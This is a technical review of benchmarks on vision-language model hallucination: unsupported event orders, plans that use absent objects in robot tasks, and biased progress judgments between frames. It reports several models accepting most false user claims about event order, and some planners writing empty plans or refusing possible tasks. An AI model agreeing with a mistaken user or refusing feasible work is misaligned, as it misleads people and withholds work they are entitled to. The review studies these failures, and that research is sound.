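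Unsupported answers in EvOrderBench were more accurate than guesses. Feng and colleagues considered only cases where a model chose the same action under both arrangements of the answer letters, to remove the effect of letter preferences. For 13 open configurations, these answers matched the true order 58% to 84% of the time. When the models saw only the action descriptions, they did no better than chance, so the insufficient frames must contain weak clues, such as one object lying on top of another.

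A person might reasonably want an answer like "probably the notebook", but EvOrderBench allows only A, B or "unclear". It therefore can't distinguish a model that would have hedged from one that was sure.

### The effect of reasoning before answering

Reasoning helped all four open models that Feng and colleagues tested in both modes. The table gives the change in percentage points, and the last column shows how often the model wrongly withheld an order that the frames established.

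| Model | Correct order | Withheld, neither shown | Withheld, one shown | Withheld, both shown | Wrongly withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-VL-7B-RL | +19.3 | +15.9 | +30.2 | +56.1 | 9.0% → 10.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | +18.0 | +0.5 | +30.8 | +13.1 | 12.1% → 4.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | +5.8 | +1.8 | +27.1 | +46.1 | 1.5% → 5.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | +4.7 | +5.2 | +45.6 | +45.3 | 1.2% → 3.3% |

General caution can't explain these gains, because false withholding rose by less than four points for three models and fell for Qwen3.8-27B. The results for MiMo-VL-7B-RL and Qwen3.8-27B are the best evidence that reasoning itself helps, because the researchers switched it on and off in the same model, whereas the two Qwen3-VL comparisons use separately trained versions. Qwen3.8-27B took about 30 times as long to generate its answers with reasoning on, although the researchers didn't design the runs as a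 speed test.

Other studies disagree about whether reasoning helps models withhold answers. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found that training text models to reason reduced withholding by 24% on average. In VirtueBench, most reasoning versions withheld more accurately, but Qwen3-VL-32B's rate with 64 frames fell from 60.2% to 43.1%.

Feng and colleagues suggest that reasoning helped in their test because the prompt specifies exactly what an answer requires, which gives the model something to check. Pramono and colleagues' results partly support this. When their prompt didn't mention withholding, the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL withheld on 29% of unanswerable items and the ordinary version on 38%. When they told the models to say "I don't know" if the evidence was insufficient, the reasoning version did better, with 74% against 66%. But VirtueBench's main prompt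 also included an instruction not to guess, so such an instruction isn't always enough, and EvOrderBench's more detailed rules may matter.

Reasoning can also produce an unsupported answer. In 258 of the additional inputs, the first frame already shows the result of one action. One question asks whether someone put a green or a red piece on the table first. The green piece is there from the start, and the red one appears later. Qwen3.8-27B reasoned that green must have come first, since otherwise the red piece would have been visible at the start. This follows only if someone placed both pieces during the recording, and the prompt states that neither action is guaranteed to have happened. With reasoning, the model correctly withheld an order on 24.0% of inputs like this, down from 42.8% without it.

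The label is correct under the benchmark's rules, but this is a milder failure than naming the lamp. Someone who asks which piece went down first usually assumes that both did, and under that assumption the model's deduction is sound. These inputs don't count toward the scores in the main table.

### Selected frames and a strict prompt

Feng and colleagues chose frames to control whether they showed the order, rather than sampling them at a fixed rate. About half of the inputs don't contain enough evidence to determine the order, and nobody has measured how often ordinary sampling produces such inputs. An 83% withholding rate therefore doesn't measure how often a model would hallucinate an order on ordinary video questions.

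The selection could also give models a shortcut. L and P usually have frames bunched near the start and end, and a model might answer "unclear" because of that pattern. A small group of L and P inputs that do establish the order serves as a control. The closed models answered "unclear" on only 1% to 9% of the 90 queries about these inputs, compared with 92% to 98% of the queries about insufficient L and P inputs. These models evidently weren't relying on the pattern, though 90 queries is a small sample.

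The prompt is probably the biggest reason to expect worse results in ordinary use. It tells models not to assume that an unseen action happened, not to infer order from routines, and to answer "unclear" unless the images establish the order of both actions. Few users would include all these instructions. In Pramono and colleagues' tests, adding an instruction to admit insufficient evidence raised withholding from 30% to 83% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 10% to 57% for GPT-5 with high reasoning. Without such an instruction, a system may withhold at rates closer to the lower figures. The same concern applies to robot planners that don't refuse impossible tasks.

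Feng and colleagues also tried other prompts on four open models, and none improved both ordering and withholding. The most explicit prompt raised Gemma 4's withholding to 94.5% but cut its accuracy on orderable inputs to 18.8%.

Most of the families (532 of 579) come from one dataset, Perception Test. Only 17 come from CaptainCook4D, a collection of cooking videos, where Qwen3.8-27B with reasoning scored 73.5% overall instead of 89.6%. That sample is too small to show that cooking videos are harder, but the lower score is a reason not to assume that the main results apply to them.

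### Using reversed frames to decide when to withhold

A separate program can also decide when to withhold an order. *Caved or Convinced* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) developed one while studying what happens when a user asserts an order of events. The study inserted two short, unrelated action clips into a background video, then made a second version with the clips swapped. A claim about which clip came first is therefore true for one version and false for the other.

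Whether the sampled frames can show either event depends partly on the coverage ratio:

ρ = event length × number of frames / video length

Suppose an event lasts 3 seconds and a model receives 16 evenly spaced frames from a 160-second video. The frames are 10 seconds apart and ρ is 0.3, so a randomly timed set of frames has a 30% chance of including the event. The chance that the frames show both of two such events is at most 30%.

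If the frames miss both events, the twins look identical to the model, so it accepts true and false claims equally often. When the frames captured both events, five of the nine open models Cao and colleagues tested could read the order reasonably well if the user made no claim, but four of those five still accepted 82% to 95% of false claims. More frames alone would therefore not stop those four from agreeing with a mistaken user.

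Cao and colleagues' program ignores the user's claim and shows the model the frames forward and then reversed. It calculates

R = average of (P(A first | forward) − P(A first | reversed))

over several samples of frames. A model that gives "A first" a probability of 0.9 in both directions has R = 0, which suggests that its answer doesn't come from the order of the frames. A model that gives 0.9 forward and 0.2 reversed has R = 0.7. If R is at least 0.3 or at most −0.3, the program reports the order that its sign indicates. Otherwise it samples more frames, and eventually withholds.

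| Model | Correct with both events captured, no claim | False claims accepted | True claims accepted | Videos the program answers | Correct when it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo2-8B | 83% | 87% | 99% | 85% | 95% |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 78% | 95% | 99% | 74% | 97% |
| InternVL3-8B | 76% | 26% | 77% | 70% | 97% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 76% | 93% | 98% | 47% | 92% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 73% | 82% | 95% | 63% | 100% |

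For the four models that couldn't read the order, the program withheld on 87% to 94% of videos.

The method also seems well suited to detecting a tendency to put the visible event first. When Cao and colleagues left only the earlier event in the frames, LLaVA-OneVision-7B gave the correct order about 75% of the time. With only the later event, it was right about 28% of the time. Such a tendency fits these results better than Cao and colleagues' explanation, the event's position in the sequence, because a model using position should have placed the later event second. A model with this tendency would give the same answer when the frames were reversed, so R would stay near zero.

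The program would need changes to work for the lamp and notebook. Cao and colleagues used actions that a model can recognize from a single frame, such as a sport, and these look the same when the frames are reversed. When the lamp frames are reversed, the lamp goes from lit to unlit. Nobody turns it on, so a model that reads the frames correctly has no order to report.

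## Measuring absent objects in robot plans

A robot may be told to do something its surroundings make impossible, such as put knives in a dishwasher when the kitchen has none. It should then explain the problem instead of giving a plan. In *HEAL*, Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) tested how often language models plan to use the missing object anyway. They warn that a robot following such a plan might put the knives in an empty cabinet or try to press buttons on a bare wall.

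### How an absent object gets into a plan

An embodied agent is a robot or simulated robot whose actions depend on how a model interprets its surroundings. The agent's planner selects its actions. The system that Chakraborty and colleagues studied works in three steps.

1. A perception program turns the camera's view into a text list of objects, with each object's current state and the states it could take.
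2. A language model reads the list and the instruction, then writes goals. A node goal gives an object a state, such as (kettle, on). An edge goal relates two objects, such as (mug, next to, kettle).
3. Other programs turn the goals into actions and movements.

Suppose the instruction is "Turn on the kettle and put the mug next to it", and the list contains a mug and a counter but no kettle. If the model writes both goals anyway, the programs in the third step receive goals that treat the kettle as real. The robot may then look for the kettle or act on another object.

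HEAL classifies a goal as a hallucination if it names an object that isn't on the list or a state that isn't allowed. It doesn't test for wrong positions, counts or attributes.

In most of the tests, the models received the scene as text, so poor vision can't explain their errors. HEAL mainly measures whether a model uses the correct scene information it is given. A planner that reads the scene from a camera image can also make vision errors.

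### Four mismatches between instruction and scene

Chakraborty and colleagues took an existing set of household tasks in two simulators, VirtualHome and BEHAVIOR, and changed either the instruction or the list of objects to produce 2,574 prompts.

| Change | Example | Prompts in VirtualHome | Prompts in BEHAVIOR | Correct response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distractor added to the instruction | A laundry task that also mentions a refrigerator the scene lacks | 338 | 100 | The original goals |
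| Needed object removed from the scene | "Place the books into the carton" with no books | 582 | 678 | No plan |
| Objects renamed in the scene | The instruction mentions a bucket, and the list has a "pail" | 338 | 100 | The original goals, with the new names |
| Scene replaced | "Place book on the shelf" with only a scanner, a table and a floor | 338 | 100 | No plan |

The evaluation covered 12 models, from small open ones to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Gemini 2.5 Flash was run with and without "thinking", in which it reasons before answering.

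### CHAIR and POPE for plans

HEAL adapts both of the standard measures of object hallucination.

- **CHAIR**, the share of objects mentioned in the plan that are hallucinated, as in CHAIRi for captions.
- **POPE**, the share of absent objects that the plan mentions: absent objects mentioned / absent objects asked about.

HEAL's POPE questions, such as "Is a washing machine mentioned?", are about the robot's plan rather than an image. They all concern absent objects, so the result resembles a false-positive rate rather than an F1 score, and lower is better.

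CHAIR and POPE scores can differ a lot. If a scene lacks ten objects and a plan names two of them plus one object that is present, the plan's CHAIR score is 2/3, or 67%, while its POPE score is 2/10, or 20%. Gemma-2-9B had a similar result in BEHAVIOR with the scene replaced. It mentioned only 19.74% of the absent objects, but 73.1% of the objects it mentioned were hallucinated.

An empty plan mentions no absent objects, so a planner that never wrote anything would get a perfect POPE score. Anyone using these figures therefore also needs to know whether the planner can complete feasible tasks.

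### Which changes misled the models

The table gives HEAL's POPE scores in VirtualHome for eight of the 12 models, as percentages.

| Model | Distractor added | Needed object removed | Objects renamed | Scene replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.0 | 8.27 | 7.21 | 20.08 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.2 | 45.53 | 36.64 | 40.07 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking off | 5.18 | 39.00 | 20.03 | 47.07 |
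| Llama-3.3-70B | 21.02 | 46.74 | 21.82 | 60.10 |
| GPT-4o | 3.45 | 31.10 | 27.04 | 60.91 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking on | 0.2 | 50.86 | 7.82 | 61.89 |
| Llama-3-8B | 60.51 | 36.60 | 27.36 | 66.45 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 81.02 | 46.56 | 28.34 | 66.78 |
| Qwen-14B | 72.69 | 47.59 | 17.10 | 70.68 |

Larger models were much better at ignoring distractors, but size helped little when a needed object was missing. Llama-3-8B named the missing object less often than Llama-3.3-70B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Gemini 2.5 Flash.

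Thinking helped Gemini 2.5 Flash ignore distractors and use the new names, but the model did worse with thinking on when the task was impossible. When the scene was replaced, it mentioned 61.89% of the absent objects with thinking on and 47.07% with thinking off. The published percentages fit a total of 614 absent objects, of which the model named 380 with thinking on and 289 with it off, so the gap is too large to be chance.

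The written reasoning of two smaller models suggests how this can happen. When asked to do laundry in a scene without a washing machine, one wrote that "the washing machine isn't listed in the initial objects, but it's implied". It inferred that the machine existed because the task required one. Neither model was Gemini, so this explanation may not apply to Gemini.

Rates were lower in BEHAVIOR, where no model mentioned more than 26% of the absent objects when the scene was replaced. Chakraborty and colleagues suggest this is because BEHAVIOR's instructions closely match the goals, such as putting a modem under a table. A VirtualHome instruction such as writing an email requires the model to work out that it needs a computer and a keyboard, which gives it more chances to add something that isn't there.

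### Mentions that may be harmless

Renaming is the least convincing of the four tests. In one example, the instruction was to leave the soap in the bucket and put the bucket next to the sink, and the list contained a detergent, a pail and a basin. The model's goals were to put the detergent inside the pail and the "bucket" next to the basin. It evidently treated the bucket and the pail as the same thing, but HEAL counted "bucket" as a hallucination.

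This isn't an object hallucination by the definition used for images, because the container is there. If the next program can match synonyms, it would carry out the plan correctly, but if it needs an exact match, it would find no bucket and fail. In that case the error is real, and fixing it requires a consistent list of names rather than better perception.

Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that renaming causes the least hallucination overall, but for Claude 3.5 Sonnet it gave the highest CHAIR score of the four changes (31.0%, up from 2.1% on unmodified prompts). Some of that increase may come from harmless synonyms being counted as hallucinations, which would affect the comparison between models.

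The distractor test has a similar problem. In a scene with no printer, one modified instruction was to put books on a shelf without bumping into the printer. The model wrote a goal that the robot must not touch the printer, and HEAL counted this as a hallucination. A robot can't touch a printer that doesn't exist, so the goal is already met unless the unknown name causes a software error.

Some of the hallucinated states also look more like formatting errors. For example, one model gave a coffee filter the state "INSIDE coffee_maker" when it should have written an edge goal relating the two objects.

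### Wrong plans without any invented object

A plan can also avoid hallucination and still be wrong. One model was asked to turn on a washing machine in a scene that had only a bathroom and a shower, and it planned to turn on the shower. The shower was on the list and "on" was an allowed state, so the plan passed HEAL's hallucination check. In another case, a model was asked to pick up and stroke a cat. It wrote that there was no cat and the goal couldn't be fulfilled, but planned to pick up some clothes instead.

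The published figures allow an estimate of how common such plans are. In the removal test, each prompt seems to have had one missing object, so the POPE score is the share of plans that name it. Chakraborty and colleagues also report how many of the other responses were refusals or empty plans. Together, these figures give the outcomes for VirtualHome's 582 removal prompts.

| Model | Names the missing object | Plans without it | Refuses or writes no plan |
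|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8% | 73% | 18% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 47% | 49% | 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking on | 51% | 45% | 4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 46% | 51% | 3% |
| Mistral Large | 55% | 44% | 1% |

Gemini 2.0 Flash rarely named the missing object, but it wrote a plan for about 82% of the prompts, so refusals don't explain most of its low hallucination rate.

Some of the plans in the middle column are acceptable. If the soap is missing from a laundry task, a plan to run the machine without it may be what the user would want. HEAL's rule that the correct response is no plan is too strict here, and the published figures don't separate sensible partial plans from plans like the shower one. The rule makes more sense when the whole scene has been replaced. In that setting, 74% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's hallucination-free responses were refusals or empty plans, compared with 66% for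 Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 17% for Mistral Large.

Plans without hallucinations were often wrong for possible tasks too. For five of the larger models, Chakraborty and colleagues compared the goals in these plans with the reference goals. Even with unmodified prompts, the best F1 score was about 43%, from Gemini 2.5 Flash. Some of the mismatches may be acceptable alternatives, but a low CHAIR or POPE score is weak evidence that a plan will work.

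### The small test with images

Chakraborty and colleagues also gave three vision-language models the scene as an image, as text or as both. They used only the distractor test in VirtualHome, because the other three changes would have required new images from the simulator. The table shows the share of absent objects mentioned.

| Model | Image | Text | Image and text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL-7B | 31.84% | 30.32% | 24.37% |
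| LLaMA-11B-Vision | 46.90% | 41.49% | 36.44% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 36.67% | 32.99% | 24.14% |

All three models did best when given both the image and the text. Chakraborty and colleagues attribute this to the models checking one source against the other, but they didn't test that explanation. The models might instead have given the scene more weight because it was presented twice. Qwen-VL's results with images and with text differed little, so most of its errors with images probably don't come from failing to recognize what is in them. The test doesn't show how these models would respond to an image with a needed object removed, which is closer to the dishwasher problem.

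### Telling the model about its mistake

HEAL includes two attempts at correction, both of which ask the model to revise its plan.

- **Knowledge-Augmented Feedback** tells the model that its previous response is inconsistent with the scene, without saying how.
- **Self-Correcting Woodpecker** names the hallucinated objects and tells the model that the scene doesn't contain them.

Naming the objects worked much better. For distractors, it cut the share of absent objects mentioned from 61–81% to 0–5% in the three small models tested. It worked less well when the scene had been replaced.

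| Model | Before feedback | General feedback | Missing objects named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 66.45% | 59.12% | 25.41% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 66.78% | 60.59% | 34.69% |
| Qwen-14B | 70.68% | 55.37% | 42.35% |

A distractor is easy to drop because the rest of the task still makes sense without it. When the scene is replaced, removing the absent objects leaves no task to do, and the models often kept them in their plans even after being told they weren't there.

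The more effective method requires a list of the hallucinated objects, but a program that can produce that list could reject the plan without querying the model again. That would be more reliable than prompting Qwen-14B to correct itself, although it wouldn't catch the shower.

### Newer planners and missing objects

*The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models with images from robotics datasets. Its benchmark, RoboAbstention, includes 1,250 instructions that mention a missing object, such as "Give me the rubber duck" when there is no duck. Claude Sonnet 4.6 listed what was in each image and suggested absent objects, and a program used templates to turn these into instructions. GPT-5.4 Mini judged whether each response gave a plan or withheld one. Its judgments matched human labels for 97.5% of 200 responses.

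| Model | Withheld a plan when the object was missing |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 47.7% |
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 31.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 23.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 12.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 10.4% |

Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 is designed for robots, yet it withheld less than half as often as the general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Flash. More reasoning again made performance worse, with GPT-5.4 Mini's withholding rate falling from 12.7% with no reasoning to 9.4%, 7.0% and 4.6% as Yeke and colleagues raised the reasoning level.

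These rates might be lower still for more plausible objects. Claude was prompted for absent objects that would be surprising in the scene, so questions about them are more like POPE's random questions than its adversarial ones. Claude's score may also be higher because Claude decided which objects were absent.

However, some of the plans scored as failures are reasonable, since a robot that can move might sensibly search for an object before giving up. Under the judge's instructions, "I would first scan the area to locate it" counts as withholding, but a response that then describes picking the object up can count as acting. Across all the benchmark's categories, 287 of GPT-5.4's failures were of this kind. Another 430 involved an invented target, such as a nonexistent red card beside a box, and are much clearer hallucinations.

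The ordinary prompt asked the models what they would do to complete the task and didn't mention withholding. In a test on 1,000 instructions from all categories, adding explicit rules about when to withhold raised the withholding rate from 18.2% to 90.8% for Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 and from 15.4% to 88.3% for GPT-5.4 Mini. But models should decline every instruction in the benchmark, so a model that declined everything would score 100%. The results don't show how often the added rules would make these models refuse tasks that can be done.

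The test dates from May 2026 and doesn't include GPT-6.1 Sol or Gemini 4 Argon. In EvOrderBench, both models did well at not giving an order of events when it was unsupported, but the prompt gave them strict rules for doing so.

### Empty plans for possible tasks

*VAGUEBENCH* (Qu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence about unnecessary refusals. All its tasks are possible, so it doesn't test absent objects. It has 1,303 pairs of instructions for a simulated home. Each pair has a detailed version and a version that leaves out inessential details. For example, "Wash the cabbage in the sink, put the cabbage on the counter" becomes "Wash the cabbage and place it on the counter". Three people had to agree that both versions meant the same thing.

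| Model | Tasks completed, detailed → short | Empty plans, detailed → short |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.1% → 39.5% | 10.3% → 18.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 43.5% → 28.4% | 10.7% → 18.0% |
| InternVL-3-78B | 38.5% → 31.6% | 33.5% → 39.3% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 35.4% → 29.9% | 15.4% → 21.6% |

InternVL-3 wrote an empty plan for a third of the detailed instructions even though every task was possible, so an empty plan is weak evidence that a model has noticed a missing object. In HEAL's removal and replacement tests, a model that often failed to write a plan would get credit for caution.

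The short instructions also led the agent to make wrong substitutions when the right object was available. Given the short version of the cabbage task, it used the faucet instead of the sink, which was present. The error resembles the one in the shower case, so this kind of error doesn't require an absent object.

Qu and colleagues found that they could reduce the problem by prompting the planner to focus on the target object and its final state, avoid assuming unstated details, and ignore unnecessary context. With this prompt, Qwen2.5-VL-72B completed about 35% of tasks with short instructions instead of 28%, but its success on detailed instructions fell from 43.5% to 40.0%. The relative drop in completed tasks from detailed to short instructions shrank from 34.7% to 11.3%.

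They also report that larger models are more sensitive to missing details, since the relative drop was only 4.2% for the 3B version of Qwen2.5-VL. But that model completed just 1.9% of the tasks with detailed instructions and 1.8% with short ones, so its score had little room to fall. Better evidence is that the relative drop was 10.9% for the 32B version and 34.7% for the 72B version.

A fairer test of refusal would score matched pairs, as EvOrderBench does. To pass, a planner would have to write a correct plan when the needed object is present and refuse the same instruction when the object is removed. HEAL's removal prompts could form such pairs, because each is an altered version of an ordinary prompt.

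### Stopping a bad plan before the robot moves

A robot doesn't always physically act on an absent object in its plan. *Learning Structured Robot Policies from Vision-Language Models via Synthetic Neuro-Symbolic Supervision* (Adami, Tubaldo and colleagues, 2026) trains a 12-billion-parameter model to write behavior trees, which are programs made of actions and condition checks that each return success, failure or running. The model receives an image, an instruction, and a list of objects whose positions a separate perception system keeps up to date.

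When asked to put "the black object on top of the white object" in a scene with neither, the model wrote a valid tree. It invented the labels black_cylinder_0 and white_cube_1, which followed the naming pattern of the real objects. According to Adami and colleagues, the tree halts before any movement because the perception system can't find black_cylinder_0, so the first check on its position fails. HEAL would still count this plan as a hallucination.

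Their explanation seems incomplete. The check tests whether the gripper is at the object's position. It normally isn't at the start of a task, so the check would fail for a real object too, and the tree would then move the arm. The robot more likely stops because the invented object has no position to move to. Adami and colleagues don't report the number of trials or how often the hallucinations or halts occurred.

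This protection also works only for names that the perception system can't find. If the planner substitutes a real object, as with the shower, the lookup succeeds and the robot acts. The same would happen if the perception system itself reported an object that isn't there.

Models that turn images and instructions directly into movements produce no written plan that can be searched for the names of absent objects. In *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), researchers removed a bottle of salad dressing from a simulated scene, and the model still made the grasping motion where the bottle usually stood. *Clutter-Robust Vision-Language-Action Models through Object-Centric and Geometry Grounding* (2025) describes models that grasp almost unconditionally when the object on the table is not the one requested.

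Another safeguard is to have a second model compare the plan with the image. *Playful Agentic Robot Learning* (2026) prompts this checker to flag steps such as picking up a milk carton when nothing resembling one is visible. This could catch invented objects, but the checker can give the same kind of false "yes" that POPE measures, particularly for objects that fit the scene.

These checks also have to distinguish absent objects from hidden ones. In *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding* (2026), a robot has to put a bowl in the sink, but the bowl is inside a closed cabinet. An ordinary vision-language planner plans as if the bowl were within reach, and its plan fails. Refusing the task because no bowl is visible would also be a mistake. The paper's system allows for the bowl being hidden and opens the cabinet first.

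A robot with a camera usually has to search before it can conclude that something is absent, and it may stop too soon. HEAL avoids this difficulty by giving the model a list that serves as the complete scene. In *VLN-NF* (2026), a navigation benchmark in which some targets don't exist, adding a "not found" action could make an agent give up prematurely. *Vision to Geometry* (2025) gives examples of better behavior, such as an agent that searches a home for a Christmas tree and stops when it has established that there isn't one.

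In *Evidence-Gated Task and Motion Planning with Vision-Language Models* (2026), a vision-language model decides after each observation whether to plan, gather more evidence or halt. Testing such a planner requires three versions of each scene, with the object in view, hidden or absent, because a planner that always searches would look cautious when the object is hidden or absent but never finish the task when it is in view.

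## Judging a robot's task progress from pairs of frames

Even with a sound plan, a robot has to check whether the plan is working. One way to test whether a model can judge this is to show it two frames from a recording of a robot at work and ask which shows the task closer to completion. If the task is to put a mug next to a kettle, a frame with the mug in place is closer to completion than one with the mug still on a shelf. As long as the robot makes steady progress, the frame closer to completion is also the later one, so a wrong answer amounts to an order hallucination.

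### What robots use the answer for

According to *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026), developers now use models that watch robots to reward a robot during training, filter its training data, rank control programs and trigger another attempt. Developers typically treat the model's judgment as ground truth.

Progress is hard to judge even for models built for robots. Google's announcement *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that the model sorted video frames into five levels of task progress with 57.4% accuracy, compared with 20% for random guessing. The announcement doesn't give the number of errors that were off by just one level.

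The main study of frame pairs, from April 2026, is by Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Progressive Training Strategy for Embodied Vision-Language Models to Mitigate Spatio-Temporal Hallucinations*. They propose turning a model's choices between frames into a reward. A second, smaller model gives each frame a reward r, and the rewards of two frames A and B imply a probability:

P(A is closer to completion than B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

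Training adjusts the rewards until these probabilities match the first model's choices. The robot then learns to repeat actions that lead to frames with high rewards. Yang and colleagues also suggest stopping a robot after many consecutive judgments that it is moving away from its goal.

Both uses fail if the model favors the second frame regardless of what it shows. Given frames in the order they were recorded, it would report progress even while the robot carried the mug away from the kettle. Training would then reward later frames whatever the robot had done, and the robot would never stop because the model would keep reporting progress. Yang and colleagues don't report using these judgments to train or stop a robot.

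### Showing each pair in both orders

A tester can detect this bias by asking about each pair twice, with the frames swapped the second time. Suppose frame A shows the mug on the shelf and frame B shows it next to the kettle. The correct answer is "the second frame" in forward order (A, then B) and "the first frame" in reverse order (B, then A).

| Model's behavior | Forward accuracy | Reverse accuracy | Average | Pairs right in both orders |
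|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the second frame | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Always picks the first frame | 0% | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Flips a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Compares where the mug is | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The first model would get a perfect score on a test that used only forward pairs. Its average score shows that it does no better than guessing, but the separate scores are needed to see why.

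HallusionBench also reverses frames, but its questions require the model to recognize the direction of an action. In the frame-pair task, the model can answer by comparing two still scenes, so a large gap between forward and reverse accuracy is good evidence that the position of the frames affects its answers.

If a tester uses equal numbers of forward and reverse pairs and the model always picks one of the frames, the two scores also reveal how often it picks the second:

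Share of "second" answers = (forward accuracy + 100% − reverse accuracy) / 2

### Accuracy at different frame gaps

Yang and colleagues took frames from AgiBot World, a collection of recordings of real robots. They kept every tenth frame and trimmed irrelevant movements, such as the arm returning to its resting position, from the end of many videos. They paired frames separated by set gaps. Their test has 35,660 episodes in 29 categories, including packing groceries, washing dishes and folding clothes.

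The table shows accuracy at four of the gaps. The last two rows are for Qwen2.5-VL-7B after each of the study's two training stages.

| | Gap of 5 | Gap of 8 | Gap of 10 | Gap of 12 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97.3% | 99.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.3% | 75.0% | 80.9% | 100% |
| Seed1.6 | 66.2% | 73.3% | 82.9% | 98.3% |
| GPT-4o | 71.1% | 77.8% | 79.2% | 79.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 53.1% | 57.3% | 56.1% | 56.5% |
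| After stage 1 | 68.3% | 73.7% | 75.6% | 77.8% |
| After stages 1 and 2 | 82.4% | 87.1% | 88.6% | 88.7% |

Small gaps are harder because less changes between the frames. People still got nearly all of them right, so the frames usually contain enough evidence. The fully trained model did much better than Gemini 2.5 Pro on small gaps but worse on the largest.

Some rows seem to use only part of the test. Gemini's scores at all eight gaps are consistent with a sample of 136 questions per gap, and the human scores with about 110. If so, Gemini's perfect score is compatible with a true accuracy of about 97%. These samples are large enough to show that people beat Gemini on small gaps, but not to rank models a few points apart.

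Yang and colleagues label the later frame in each pair as closer to completion. These labels are easy to produce but wrong when a robot drops an object or undoes a step. The high human scores suggest that such errors are rare in this test, which would also mean that the test has few examples of a robot losing progress. Those are the cases where a reward or a stopping rule most needs to be right.

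### The two training stages

In stage 1, Qwen2.5-VL-7B learned to describe the evidence before answering. For the training data, Yang and colleagues had another model, Seed1.6-Pro, describe the spatial differences between two frames, such as whether the gripper touches an object and how far the object is from its target. They asked about each pair in both orders and discarded pairs that got inconsistent answers. People checked 10,000 of the remaining examples, though the paper doesn't report how many contained errors.

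In stage 2, the same model trains on frame pairs labeled only with the correct answer. These pairs need no written descriptions, so they are much easier to collect. The two kinds of data together contain 34.7 million examples, half in forward order and half in reverse.

In stage 2, average accuracy rose as Yang and colleagues added data, but the scores for each frame order were much less steady. The first column gives the amount of answer-only data as a percentage of the stage 1 data.

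| Answer-only data | Forward | Reverse | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14.3% | 56.3% | 55.2% | 55.8% |
| 28.6% | 34.6% | 94.2% | 64.4% |
| 42.9% | 73.0% | 79.4% | 76.2% |
| 100% | 86.0% | 80.3% | 83.2% |

At 28.6%, the model picked the first frame about 80% of the time. Its average accuracy had improved by nearly nine points, but it now had a strong bias opposite to the one the training was meant to remove. Anyone who fine-tunes a model for this task should therefore check both orders at every stage, even when the average is rising.

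With the smallest amount of stage 2 data, the model also scored well below its stage 1 scores of 68.3% to 77.8%. Perhaps it initially did worse because it had to answer without writing out its reasoning, but the paper doesn't test this.

### Which model had the 70-point gap

According to the paper's abstract, the method reduced the gap between forward and reverse accuracy "from over 70% to only 6.53%". The larger figure comes from a variant that Yang and colleagues trained for comparison, not from an off-the-shelf model. That variant used a classifier, a small added component that outputs one of the two answers directly. The table compares the trained variants with some untrained models. The last column is calculated with the formula above, so its values are approximate if a model ever picked neither frame.

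| Model | Forward | Reverse | Gap in points | Picks the second frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma, untrained for this task | 84.2% | 4.1% | 80.1 | 90% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, untrained for this task | 83.7% | 23.2% | 60.5 | 80% |
| NVILA-8B, untrained for this task | 41.9% | 58.9% | −17.0 | 42% |
| Variant with a classifier only | 80.3% | 9.9% | 70.4 | 85% |
| Variant with reasoning and a classifier | 84.4% | 16.3% | 68.1 | 84% |
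| Variant with reasoning only | 83.8% | 90.3% | −6.5 | 47% |

Off-the-shelf models can be just as biased, so the problem is real. The fair comparison for Qwen2.5-VL-7B is its own starting gap of 60.5 points. The bias isn't universal, though, since NVILA-8B leaned toward the first frame. Yang and colleagues say that GPT-4o collapses when the frames are reversed. But if its scores in the main results average both orders, as PaliGemma's do, it must have gotten at least 42% of the reversed pairs right even on the smallest gap, a much milder failure than PaliGemma's.

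Yang and colleagues conclude that training on answers alone lets a model exploit the order of the frames. The classifier result does not clearly support this, because in a dataset with equal numbers of forward and reverse pairs, always picking the second frame is right only half the time, so training does not reward it. The classifier variant averaged 45.1%, below the 50% expected from guessing. It may have trained too briefly to lose its initial bias, or on a different mix of pairs, but the paper gives too little detail to tell.

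The reasoning-only variant's average accuracy of 87.07% also conflicts with the main results, where the model trained only on reasoning never scores above 77.8% at any gap. The row's average, forward and reverse scores are all close to those of the model after both stages, so it may be mislabeled. If it is, the 6.53-point difference comes from the full training process, and the effect of reasoning alone is smaller than the paper suggests.

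### Mixed results on other benchmarks

The benefits carried over only partly to other tests of spatial reasoning.

- On MMSI-Bench, which has 1,000 questions about multiple images, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score rose from 25.9% to 28.3% after stage 1 and 29.6% after stage 2. Questions about how two objects relate improved from 24.5% to 33.0%, while those about moving objects fell from 39.5% to 34.2%.
- On CV-Bench, the score fell from 75.1% to 72.3% after stage 1 and returned to 75.3% after stage 2. Depth questions improved by about eight points.
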